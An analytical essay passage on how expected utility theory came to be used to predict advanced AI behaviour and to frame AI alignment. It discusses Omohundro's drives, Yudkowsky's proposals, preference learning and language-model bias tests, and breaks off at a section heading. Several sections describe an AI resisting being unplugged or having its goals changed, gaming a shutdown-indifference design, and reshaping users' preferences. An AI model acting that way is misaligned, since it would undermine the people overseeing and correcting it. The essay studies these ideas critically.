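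## How a standard for people became a model of machine minds

People have to choose between safety and speed only if advanced AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and others in his circle argued that it is dangerous by predicting how it would make decisions. They said it would maximize expected utility, and that under most utility functions it could get more utility by using the Earth for something other than keeping people alive. But these writers taught expected utility to people because people don't follow it, so they needed a reason to think that machines would.

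### The goal system of 2001

Yudkowsky's description of machines came before his advice to people. He published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June 2001, more than five years before Overcoming Bias started. The AI it describes assigns a desirability to every possible event. If an event may lead to something desirable, the AI multiplies the desirability of that outcome by the chance that the event causes it. For example, if event A is worth 14.81 and event E has an 83% chance of causing A, then E is worth 12.29. With enough computing power, the AI could skip these intermediate steps and pick whichever action best serves its final goals on average. This is expected utility maximization, though Yudkowsky didn't call it that and introduced it without von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

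In one example, the AI has a reason to want a loud noise and has noticed that flashes of light come before thunder. It can flash a computer screen at a cost of 1, and a noise is worth 100. It is 80% confident that flashes cause thunder, and if they do, a flash produces a noise 95% of the time. A flash is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100, or 76. The AI flashes the screen and nothing happens. By Bayes's rule, its confidence falls to

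$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

Another flash is still worth about 16, so the AI tries again. After the second failure, its confidence is about 1% and a flash is worth less than its disutility, so the AI gives up. Yudkowsky proposed this calculation as a substitute for the pain and frustration that make people stop.

He called such a goal system "normative", and said the phrase "godawful mess" came to mind for the human one. The book also contains two of the later arguments about AI. The first is that an AI that always took the first option in alphabetical order would keep undoing its own work, and if it could rewrite itself, this would "rapidly tear the mind apart from the inside". The second is that an AI with friendly goals wouldn't replace them, because its present goals would count against the change.

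### From a tool to a law

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, recalls that he reasoned like a Bayesian before he thought of himself as one. Someone gave him a puzzle about a mathematician who says she has two children and at least one is a boy. The expected answer for the chance that both are boys was 1/3. He said 1/2, because a mother of one boy and one girl might just as well have mentioned the girl. He was astounded that some statisticians refuse to put a probability on what she would say.

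Even so, in 2001 he still saw probability theory as a handy tool and didn't believe that intelligence had mathematical laws. Then he came across a web page that mentioned experiments on bias, and was so startled that he emailed its author to ask if they were real. The author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, and an acquaintance bought him a book of similar research. He says that seeing these psychologists treat Bayes as the gold standard helped, but only partly changed his mind.

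Yudkowsky's change of mind was completed by reading *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes would solve a problem by several legitimate methods to show that they all gave the same answer, then find the illegitimate step in other people's solutions. Yudkowsky came to see probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox", and decided to hold his AI designs to the same standard. He now wanted to understand the problem so well that he could see no other way to solve it, rather than accept a design because it seemed like a good idea. He threw out his old theories and started studying probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to machines that rewrite themselves. He also began to rely more on probability theory and cognitive psychology when thinking about human rationality.

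By his own account, research on human bias changed how he thought about AI, and his work on AI made him stricter about human reasoning. He wrote this account years later and admits he can't remember whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognized his biggest mistake.

That mistake had little to do with bias. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes working on a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes without any thought. He compared the effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and concluded that all three confine the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process. On this view, an AI consists of a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes, and it will steer the future toward the outcomes that function ranks highest. He realized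 that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

The AI Yudkowsky described in 2008 chooses in much the same way as the one he described in 2001, but by 2008 he regarded that way of choosing as a law. He had also become far more worried about what a machine would do with the wrong utility function. In 2001 he had hoped to design an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

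In a 2006 book chapter on AI, he had pictured all human minds as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds. He later warned people not to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they were a single foreign tribe. He still made general predictions about AI, although such variety seems to be a reason not to. The two are compatible only if minds can have enormously different goals but all pursue them in the same way once they are capable enough.

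### Designers who build a maximizer

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, published on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky used for his technical writing on AI, opens with the question of why an AI would care which theory of decisions is popular with academics. One possible answer is that it wouldn't have to care, because its makers would write the theory into its code. This works if designers know how to write such a program, choose to write it, and the program works as they intend. Yudkowsky planned to do this himself. He told Baez in 2011 that he hoped to finish a decision theory for self-modifying systems, implement it and run the AI.

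The companies that build today's leading AI systems train a large network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write down a utility function for the network to use. The training process may maximize an expected score, but the trained network need not have that score as its goal. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as they can.

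A program with an explicit goal may also pursue it only within a narrow domain. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned in 2008 that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games without power. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of moves it searches. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which can't consider stopping the operator because that isn't a chess move. But Omohundro was talking about "sufficiently powerful" systems that can predict what happens in the world, including what would happen if they were unplugged.

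### Machines that correct themselves

Omohundro also had an answer that doesn't depend on the designers. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, concedes that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of human beings, as behavioral economists had found, but predicts that it will describe AIs much better. According to the abstract of the paper behind the talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. Omohundro gave a shorter version of the argument, "The Basic AI Drives", at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. It has roughly four steps:

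- The AI has goals and can predict the results of its actions, including changes to its own code.
- A lasting improvement to its code helps it reach its goals from then on, so it looks for such improvements.
- If it departs from expected utility, it can lose resources and get nothing in return.
- It therefore finds its departures and removes them, until it maximizes expected utility.

Omohundro thought an AI that developed in some complicated way might not obey the axioms, so instead of assuming them, he argued that violating them wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and use up time and fuel.

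He contrasted self-improvement with evolution, using an example from when he was younger. A bird mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this weakness only if such bumpers were common where the birds lived, but an AI that can inspect its own code could look for weaknesses that nothing has triggered yet.

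The argument is plausible for repairs that take few resources. But in *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript from Memphis, Omohundro (2009) says that the AI will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and this exception may cover many irrationalities. To check whether 300 beliefs are consistent by trying every combination of true and false, a computer would have to go through $2^{300}$ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods can skip most of them, though not for every set of beliefs. Thorstad, the philosopher who questioned the value of the far future, has argued that any reasoner with limited resources must sometimes choose between coherence and accuracy. Several specialized methods that occasionally contradict each other may get more answers right than one simple, consistent method. If so,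 an AI that wants to reach its goals should keep some of its inconsistencies.

It is also unclear how an inconsistent AI would choose among repairs. As in the Linda problem, the inconsistency doesn't show which judgment to change. The driver could become consistent by reversing any one of his three preferences, and each reversal would leave him with a different favourite city.

Omohundro goes too far when he says that an agent without such weaknesses must maximize expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales pointed out in 2023 that Gustafsson's argument for the continuity axiom is not quite a money pump. The agent in it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This may be unwise, but the agent never faces a certain loss. An AI that treated infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way.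 Bales also rejects the premise that advanced AI will avoid all exploitation. He thinks modeling AI as an expected utility maximizer could still be useful, but that working out which goals an AI is likely to have may often matter more.

Some of Yudkowsky's first readers had similar doubts. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a regular contributor called Roko agreed that an expected utility maximizer won't knowingly change its utility function, but said he had seen no evidence that other minds turn into maximizers when they modify themselves. He suspected that people were applying the idea too widely because they had just learned it. Yudkowsky answered that he obviously didn't think humans were expected utility maximizers, and that not everything inside a mind works by optimization. He didn't say why self-modification would turn such a mind into a maximizer.

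Yudkowsky did have a reason to expect AIs to lack particular human biases. He told Baez that people are overconfident partly because managers prefer subordinates who make bold promises, and that a machine need not face that pressure. This is a good reason not to expect a machine to copy our errors, at least if it doesn't learn from us, but it could still make errors of its own. He acknowledged that a machine with limited computing power would still overlook specific disasters because it couldn't consider them all.

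### What a utility function rules out

Roko also described a program that outputs A, then B, and repeats forever. He thought it had no utility function. Another commenter, Shane, replied that it maximizes a function that gives 1 to alternating As and Bs and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if utility can depend on the whole history of the world, every possible agent maximizes something. He had meant a function of the state of the world at one moment, and no such function can rank A above B and also B above A.

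A third commenter, Carl, objected that the standard theory, including Omohundro's version, does apply utility to whole histories, and with good reason, since pleasure, for example, takes time. But Roko's point is important for predictions about AI. The driver who circles the San Francisco Bay wastes fuel only if he cares about where he is and not about the drive. If he enjoys driving, or values going round in that order, he is getting what he wants and his preferences need no repair.

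The AI researcher Rohin Shah later developed this into a general criticism. If a utility function can assign values to entire histories, then anything an AI does, even twitching forever, is compatible with the claim that it maximizes expected utility. If the function covers only something like money or paperclips, the claim can be used to predict the AI's behavior, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a function of that kind. Omohundro's prediction that an AI will gather resources therefore also depends on the AI caring about results in the world that more resources would help it achieve. This may well be true of AIs that companies build to get things done, but the axioms don't imply it, so the evidence would come from what the companies train them to do.

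### Losing to consistent rivals

Competition could produce maximizers even if no AI ever examined its own code. The argument works only if rivals notice inconsistent choices and profit from them, the losers shrink or disappear, and AIs face enough of this pressure. Omohundro says that markets and natural selection push agents towards rational behavior in this way, but correct only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. It follows from his premises that surviving AIs will be consistent in situations where they have had to compete, but could act as irrationally as the bird in others.

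People don't fit this argument well. We dominate every other species even though we fail the Linda problem, and the gambler in Las Vegas kept his preferences after a researcher showed him how much money they cost him. An agent with inconsistent preferences can beat a perfectly consistent one if it has better information, more money or more allies. A LessWrong reader suggested that some irrationality is even useful, because people who deceive themselves can mislead others without lying.

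More seriously, competition can also destroy consistent agents. If traders value every dollar equally, they maximize expected utility by repeatedly betting all their money on Cowen's double-or-nothing game, but nearly all of them soon go broke. A trader who follows Kelly's rule stays in business. The traders who go broke do so because of what they value, without any money pump. If AIs compete for money, we should expect the survivors to have preferences that help them keep it, which the axioms do not require.

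### Gandhi and the murder pill

In the interview with Baez, Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows what it does and doesn't want people to die. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that maximizes expected utility and can modify itself will likewise keep its utility function. Omohundro had used a similar example in Memphis, in which an arsonist tries to turn an agent who loves books into one who burns them.

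The argument requires an agent that judges a change by its present goals, understands what the change would do, and can refuse it. The argument usually holds for such an agent, but Omohundro listed some exceptions. A machine whose goal was to store a utility function that equals zero would have to replace its own. A machine might also delete part of its utility function to save memory, if it never expected to use that part. Or it might do better in a conflict if it adopted a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, a case he credited to Carl Shulman.

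He also warned that much depends on how programmers write the goal. A chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its wins can change the number and stop playing, but changing it achieves nothing if the robot's goal is to win games.

Yudkowsky called the Gandhi story an informal argument and said he couldn't make it formal. The existing mathematics of expected utility went into infinite loops when an agent considered rewriting the part of itself that does the rewriting. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, was another obstacle. It implies that no consistent proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that demanded such a guarantee might conclude that it couldn't trust its own reasoning, or that of a successor built the same way. So in 2011 even Yudkowsky, the argument's main advocate, didn't know how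 to design a machine that would keep its goals through many rounds of self-improvement. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could also lose them through a mistake, and he pointed out that it would then not want to change them back.

People sometimes accept changes to their own goals. Someone may decide to have a child or join a monastery, knowing that it will change what she cares about. If we explain her choice by saying that the change serves a deeper goal she already had, then we need to know an agent's deepest goals before we can predict which changes it will refuse.

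The story also doesn't explain why an AI would become an expected utility maximizer, since Gandhi refuses the pill without being one. If anything, it weakens Omohundro's argument about self-correction. Suppose a machine has Allais preferences and values certainty. Someone offers it a change that would make it indifferent to certainty and save it a few pennies. The machine may refuse for the same reason as Gandhi, because the change would lead it to give up sure things it now values. To predict that it will accept, we have to count its preference for certainty as a flaw in its reasoning instead of one of its goals, which is what Allais and his critics disagreed about.

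### The rational agent in AI textbooks

AI researchers in the 1990s could connect machines with expected utility without reading Yudkowsky or Omohundro. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in 1995 and became the standard textbook. It defines a rational agent as one that picks the action it can expect to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This is expected utility maximization with the designer's measure in place of the agent's preferences. The book also covers the axioms and teaches students to apply them to programs.

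Russell and Norvig warned that a bad measure produces bad behavior. A cleaning robot that scores points for the dirt it picks up can do very well by emptying its bag onto the floor and cleaning up again. But their definition gives engineers a standard for what a good program would do with the information it has, and Russell and Norvig say that perfect rationality takes too much computation to achieve in complicated environments. Someone who reads the definition as a forecast has to add one of the arguments about designers, self-correction or competition.

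The link between the theory and thinking machines is older still. In 1952 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a paper that recommended maximizing expected utility as the general rule for rational decisions. In 1965 he predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Omohundro quoted this prediction in his 2007 talk and mentioned that Yudkowsky had already quoted it that day. Economists have made the connection too. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, says that AI scientists must choose which decision theory their agents should follow, and discusses how expected utility theory could help them with problems such as unstable utility functions.

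### Who influenced whom

In 2001, Yudkowsky was already describing an AI that weighs outcomes by probability, so he didn't get the idea from the essays on bias that he began to publish in 2006. Omohundro credits von Neumann, Savage and later economists, and says that their theory appears in every graduate economics textbook. He gave his first talk on the subject in September 2007, when Overcoming Bias was less than a year old and LessWrong didn't exist. Even if the community had never written about human bias, AI researchers would still have had the definition of a rational agent, and Omohundro his theorem.

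Omohundro and Yudkowsky turned the standard into a prediction. Russell and Norvig described what a good agent should do, while Omohundro claimed that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI would come to do it, whether it started as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. He first presented this claim at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's own event, and the community discussed and repeated it for years. Bostrom turned Omohundro's list of drives into a thesis about "instrumental convergence" in 2012 and brought it to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence*. His version assumes less, because an AI that can plan and has almost any long-term goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, even if its preferences violate one or two of the axioms.

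The essays on bias may also have made readers more ready to believe the prediction. People who have learned to see every departure from expected utility as a malfunction may find it natural that a better-made mind would have none. Yudkowsky's own story fits this to some extent, but it is only his recollection. Many of his readers were programmers who could have learned the definition of a rational agent from a textbook. Nobody seems to have tested which influence was stronger.

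Historians and social scientists have studied the periods before and after this step more closely than the step itself. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston and four other historians describe how American researchers during the Cold War redefined rationality as a set of strict rules, which a computer might follow better than a person. Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2002) connects the economics of the same period with von Neumann's work on computers. These two histories suggest that expected utility was easy to apply to machines partly because the people who developed it for human decisions already had machines in mind. For the later period, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described in 2024 how a small community built the field of AI safety through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their study helps explain how an argument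 from a 2007 talk reached so many people who later worked on AI.

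## Humans as flawed maximizers in plans to align AI

Yudkowsky and Omohundro used expected utility to predict how an AI would pursue its goals. Somebody also has to give the AI the right goals, and people can't simply write theirs down. Expected utility suggested a way around this problem too. If people's choices come from a utility function plus some errors, an AI could study the choices, correct for the errors and act on the utility function. Research on bias would help it recognize the errors. The plan works only if there is some way to tell a person's errors from her values.

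### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should start by working out humanity's volition, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together.

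Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI looks inside his mind and finds that he hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Here the AI removes a desire rather than a false belief, and it does so based on Fred's own views about the person he wants to be.

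"Coherent" here means that many people's volitions agree, whereas in arguments about the axioms it means that one person's choices fit together. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement before steering humanity into a particular future than before ruling one out. He hoped that people would agree more as they learned more. He wrote that enemies' hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men love everyone. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI should stop safely rather than force an answer.

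Yudkowsky left a lot unsolved, and warned that by 2005 he might have scrapped the idea. The essay gives no method for the extrapolation. Predicting someone accurately might need a simulation so detailed that it would itself be a person. And if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but wouldn't add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off.

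He also wrote that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", so he didn't think of Fred as literally a flawed maximizer. But his plan has the same structure, since the AI must decide which parts of Fred to keep and which to correct.

### Working backwards from choices

AI researchers developed a more mathematical approach. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and a program learns to get more of it. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers the reward they are seeking. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how an AI could use this to be helpful. It would observe what the user says and does, infer her preferences, then try to improve the world according to those preferences.

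The inference needs an assumption about how people get from values to choices. If the program assumes that they always pick the best option, a single slip will mislead it. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose noisily, so that the probability of a choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,U(c)\big)$$

where $U(c)$ is its expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. With only two options, this becomes

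$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))\big)}$$

Suppose Ann's utility for tea is 1 higher than for coffee. If $\beta$ is 0, she picks at random. She picks tea 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. If she has tea on nine mornings out of ten, a program given only her choices would infer that $\beta$ times the difference in utility is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9.

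Under this model, people make mistakes at random but still favor the better option overall, so whatever Ann picks most often must be what she values most. That inference is reasonable when she is choosing tea, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. A program using the noisy model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

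Chatbot developers rely on the same kind of model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they pick, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this method to the theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose.

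### Donuts and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues tried to do better by giving the program models of particular biases. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ days away counts for only $1/(1+d)$ of its value. A person with this bias prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 55 to her today. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 100.

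In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program uses Bayes's rule to find which of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases best explain a person's path.

The researchers then gave their program three trips by the same person. Two ended at a donut shop, and one took Beth's detour to the cafe. A program that doesn't account for the bias concludes that this person prefers donuts. Theirs gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, because someone who liked donuts best would have had no reason to take the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe, but this is weak support because the margin of error includes an even split. In another experiment, though,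 people who explained such paths in their own words mentioned temptation and false beliefs, such as not knowing that a restaurant was closed.

The program can find only the kinds of error its authors thought to include. They also decided in advance that hyperbolic discounting was a bias and not part of what people value. Someone who thinks Alice really wants the donut, and that her plan to eat vegetables is a pose, would have written a different program.

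### One donut, opposite values

Perhaps an AI with enough data could work out the biases by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it couldn't. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which contains her values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behavior and contains all her rationality and biases. Many pairs produce the same behavior:

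| What Alice values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts over vegetables | Picks what she values most | Eats the donut |
| Vegetables over donuts | Picks what she values least | Eats the donut |
| Nothing at all | Eats the donut whatever her values are | Eats the donut |

The second row works for any behavior, however complicated. Write $-R$ for the opposite values, and let $-p$ be the planner that does with any values what $p$ would do with their opposites. Then

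$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

More observation won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what Alice would do in every situation. Asking her won't help either, because her answer is one more thing she does, and a perfectly perverse Alice would give the same answer as a sensible one.

Scientists usually choose the simpler of such rival explanations. If complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program, as in Solomonoff's prior, the perverse Alice is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, because only two minus signs separate them. The Alice who values nothing is among the simplest of all. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to record details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The paper proves its claims about the simple pairs for any reasonable programming language, but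 it only conjectures that the realistic account is more complicated.

We could also split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in silly ways, but physicists don't worry about this, and an engineer who only needs the right predictions can use any split that gives them. An AI meant to help Alice needs more than the right predictions. All three rows predict that she will eat the donut, but the AI should bring her donuts if the first row is true and vegetables if the second is.

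Some of the alternatives are much more believable than the perverse Alice, whom hardly anyone would believe in. A person who makes the usual pair of choices in the Allais paradox either values certainty and chose well both times, or values only the money and made a mistake because one option was certain. An AI will offer her guarantees if it infers the first, but will try to stop her from wanting them if it infers the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the paradox to show that people disagree about which choices are rational.

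They conclude that designers have to supply some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. We all seem to use such assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

A program can infer a person's preferences from her decisions very well if it makes a strong enough assumption about her. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and finds conditions under which a program can identify a person's exact preferences even if she doesn't decide optimally. For example, suppose a doctor treats patients when the chance of disease is above 20%. If she is weighing the two possible mistakes sensibly, she must consider a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. Uncertain cases help reveal this preference, because a doctor who was always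 sure of the diagnosis would treat the same patients however bad she considered each mistake. But the program must assume that the doctor is trying to avoid both mistakes.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose one such assumption, resource rationality, which is the idea that people make good use of their limited time and computing power. It rules out the perverse Alice, who would be putting a lot of thought into defeating herself. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to use in practice. It is the kind of assumption they said someone would have to add, so it doesn't refute their theorem.

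Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that preferences are the wrong thing for an AI to aim at. A person choosing between a democracy where she would be poor and a rich country without political freedom may not prefer either, and may not be indifferent. No utility function can represent this, so an AI that fits one to her choices will attribute to her a preference or an indifference she doesn't have. Preferences also change, and a ranking leaves out the reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, that people form them from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function is fine for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

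They then point out that chatbot developers mostly aren't collecting preferences anyway. A rater who says which of two answers follows the instructions better is applying a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than reporting what she wants from life. The authors would make this the official aim, so that each AI system follows standards that suit its role and that everyone it affects should help negotiate. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what a user values, leave hard choices to her, and perhaps refuse to help her hurt someone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes the same reading of the raters' judgments and adds that the training data stays fixed while users and the world change.

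This is a better description of what raters do, and it gives an AI a reason to leave some of a person's choices alone. It reduces the old problem but doesn't remove it. An assistant with excellent standards still has to realize that Fred wants the diamond and not box A, and the authors agree that it must learn each user's preferences. But it can tell Fred where the diamond is and let him choose, so it depends less on a complete theory of his errors.

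They also suggested giving a general assistant no preference between one sequence of tasks and another, because an assistant that adds up reward across tasks has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. A critic soon objected that such a system could still do better by manipulating the sequence. Suppose it switches itself off half the time, and otherwise does a task in which it has a 90% chance of good luck. If it learns its luck in advance, it can switch off every time the luck is bad and about 44% of the time when it is good. It still switches off half the time overall, but it never does an unlucky task. Having no preference about shutdown therefore doesn't stop it from using shutdown to get better results.

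More recent critics worry about how AI changes people's preferences. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly form their preferences while they interact with a system, so satisfying those preferences can't be enough to align it. A system could satisfy its users' preferences perfectly by changing what they want. Revealed preference wouldn't detect this, because the users' later choices would indicate that the system had served them well.

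*Position* (2026), whose full title calls for aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", also rejects preferences as the target, but it argues against relying on negotiation to replace them. Its reasons are that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm society, and that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. It proposes a floor of properties that no AI system may violate, whatever people prefer, with room for disagreement above it. This would protect the 20% whom Yudkowsky worried about in 2004, but somebody has to specify the floor, and he had refused to specify one because he expected to get part of it wrong.

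## What happens when language models take the same tests

Researchers can give language models the community's test questions with the same wording psychologists used with people. When Yudkowsky and Omohundro predicted that advanced AI would lack our inconsistencies, they mainly had in mind programs that could rewrite themselves. Language models' answers can show whether machines lose human biases as they become more capable, but not what a self-improving AI would become, because language models learn from human writing.

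The first studies tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) recounts that GPT-3, like people, made different choices when the wording changed from gains to losses. Other researchers found that some intuitive errors appeared as models grew larger and mostly disappeared in later chat models. The effect of gain and loss wording has lasted longer.

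### Saving 200 or losing 400

Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. One kept the disease and the original numbers, and the others concerned a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each problem had a gain version and a loss version. The models had to answer with a single letter, and each model answered every version 30 times. In some runs they could first read up to four cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The study collected 11,519 choices.

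| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap in points, no cards | Gap in points, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Four of the six gaps without cards are larger than the 50 points between Tversky and Kahneman's two groups. The cards seem to help most models, but most of the information on them counted against the gamble. That information could therefore lead a model to switch to the safe option under both wordings without recognising that they describe the same choice. The study also tested 198 students. Those who opened at most one card showed a gap of 19 points, but they answered the gain and loss questions about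 different topics, so the comparison is loose.

All six models answered without reasoning first (the researchers had switched off Gemini's thinking step), which probably matters a lot. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording swayed conversational models but not reasoning models. Payne's earlier *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of why people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. The theory often predicted the choices of reasoning models too, though how much risk the models accepted varied greatly with the scenario.

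A reasoning model might also do well on the disease problem because it has seen the answer. The problem is in many textbooks, and a model that recognises it can explain why the wording shouldn't matter. Requests for advice are harder to recognise. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for high-stakes advice and stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss, as a surgeon might mention a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the matched groups of questions. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few models reversed their advice outright. The effect was larger than the variation from asking the same question again, and it shrank considerably when the researchers put the probabilities into a standard form.

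### Linda, Allais and simple gambles

Recent models rarely break the rule that most students broke in the Linda problem. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 50 English items that test whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. A second set of 96 items tests whether a model's probabilities keep moving in one direction as the "dose" of some factor increases. The same five models failed between 28% and 33% of the time. The models may have learned the famous rule without becoming consistent in general, although the second test may be harder.

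Nobody seems to have published how often recent models give the Allais pair of answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with questions that test each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, including independence. Models of different families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. The overall score combines the four axioms, so it doesn't show how often models violate independence.

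The researchers then looked closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model, using choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. With reasoning switched on, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. It used the stated probabilities as given and showed little sign of the usual human aversion to losses.

The model's choices were more consistent than most people's, but not obviously wiser. It treated every dollar as equally valuable, which expected utility theory allows, but a homeowner who did the same would decline fire insurance. The model also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. One such choice is compatible with the theory, since the model might think the unknown odds are worse, but preferring the known odds on both sides of the bet is not. When the prompt told models to feel mild fear, they never gambled, so a few words of context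 could completely change their attitude to risk.

Even a direct Allais test would leave some doubt about which axiom had failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices by giving up completeness instead of independence, allowing that some options can't be compared. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), most models came close to perfect completeness. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom despite the similar name. It requires that adding a third option not affect the choice between the first two. Someone who maximizes a fixed utility function satisfies this condition too.

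### Fitting a utility function to 500 outcomes

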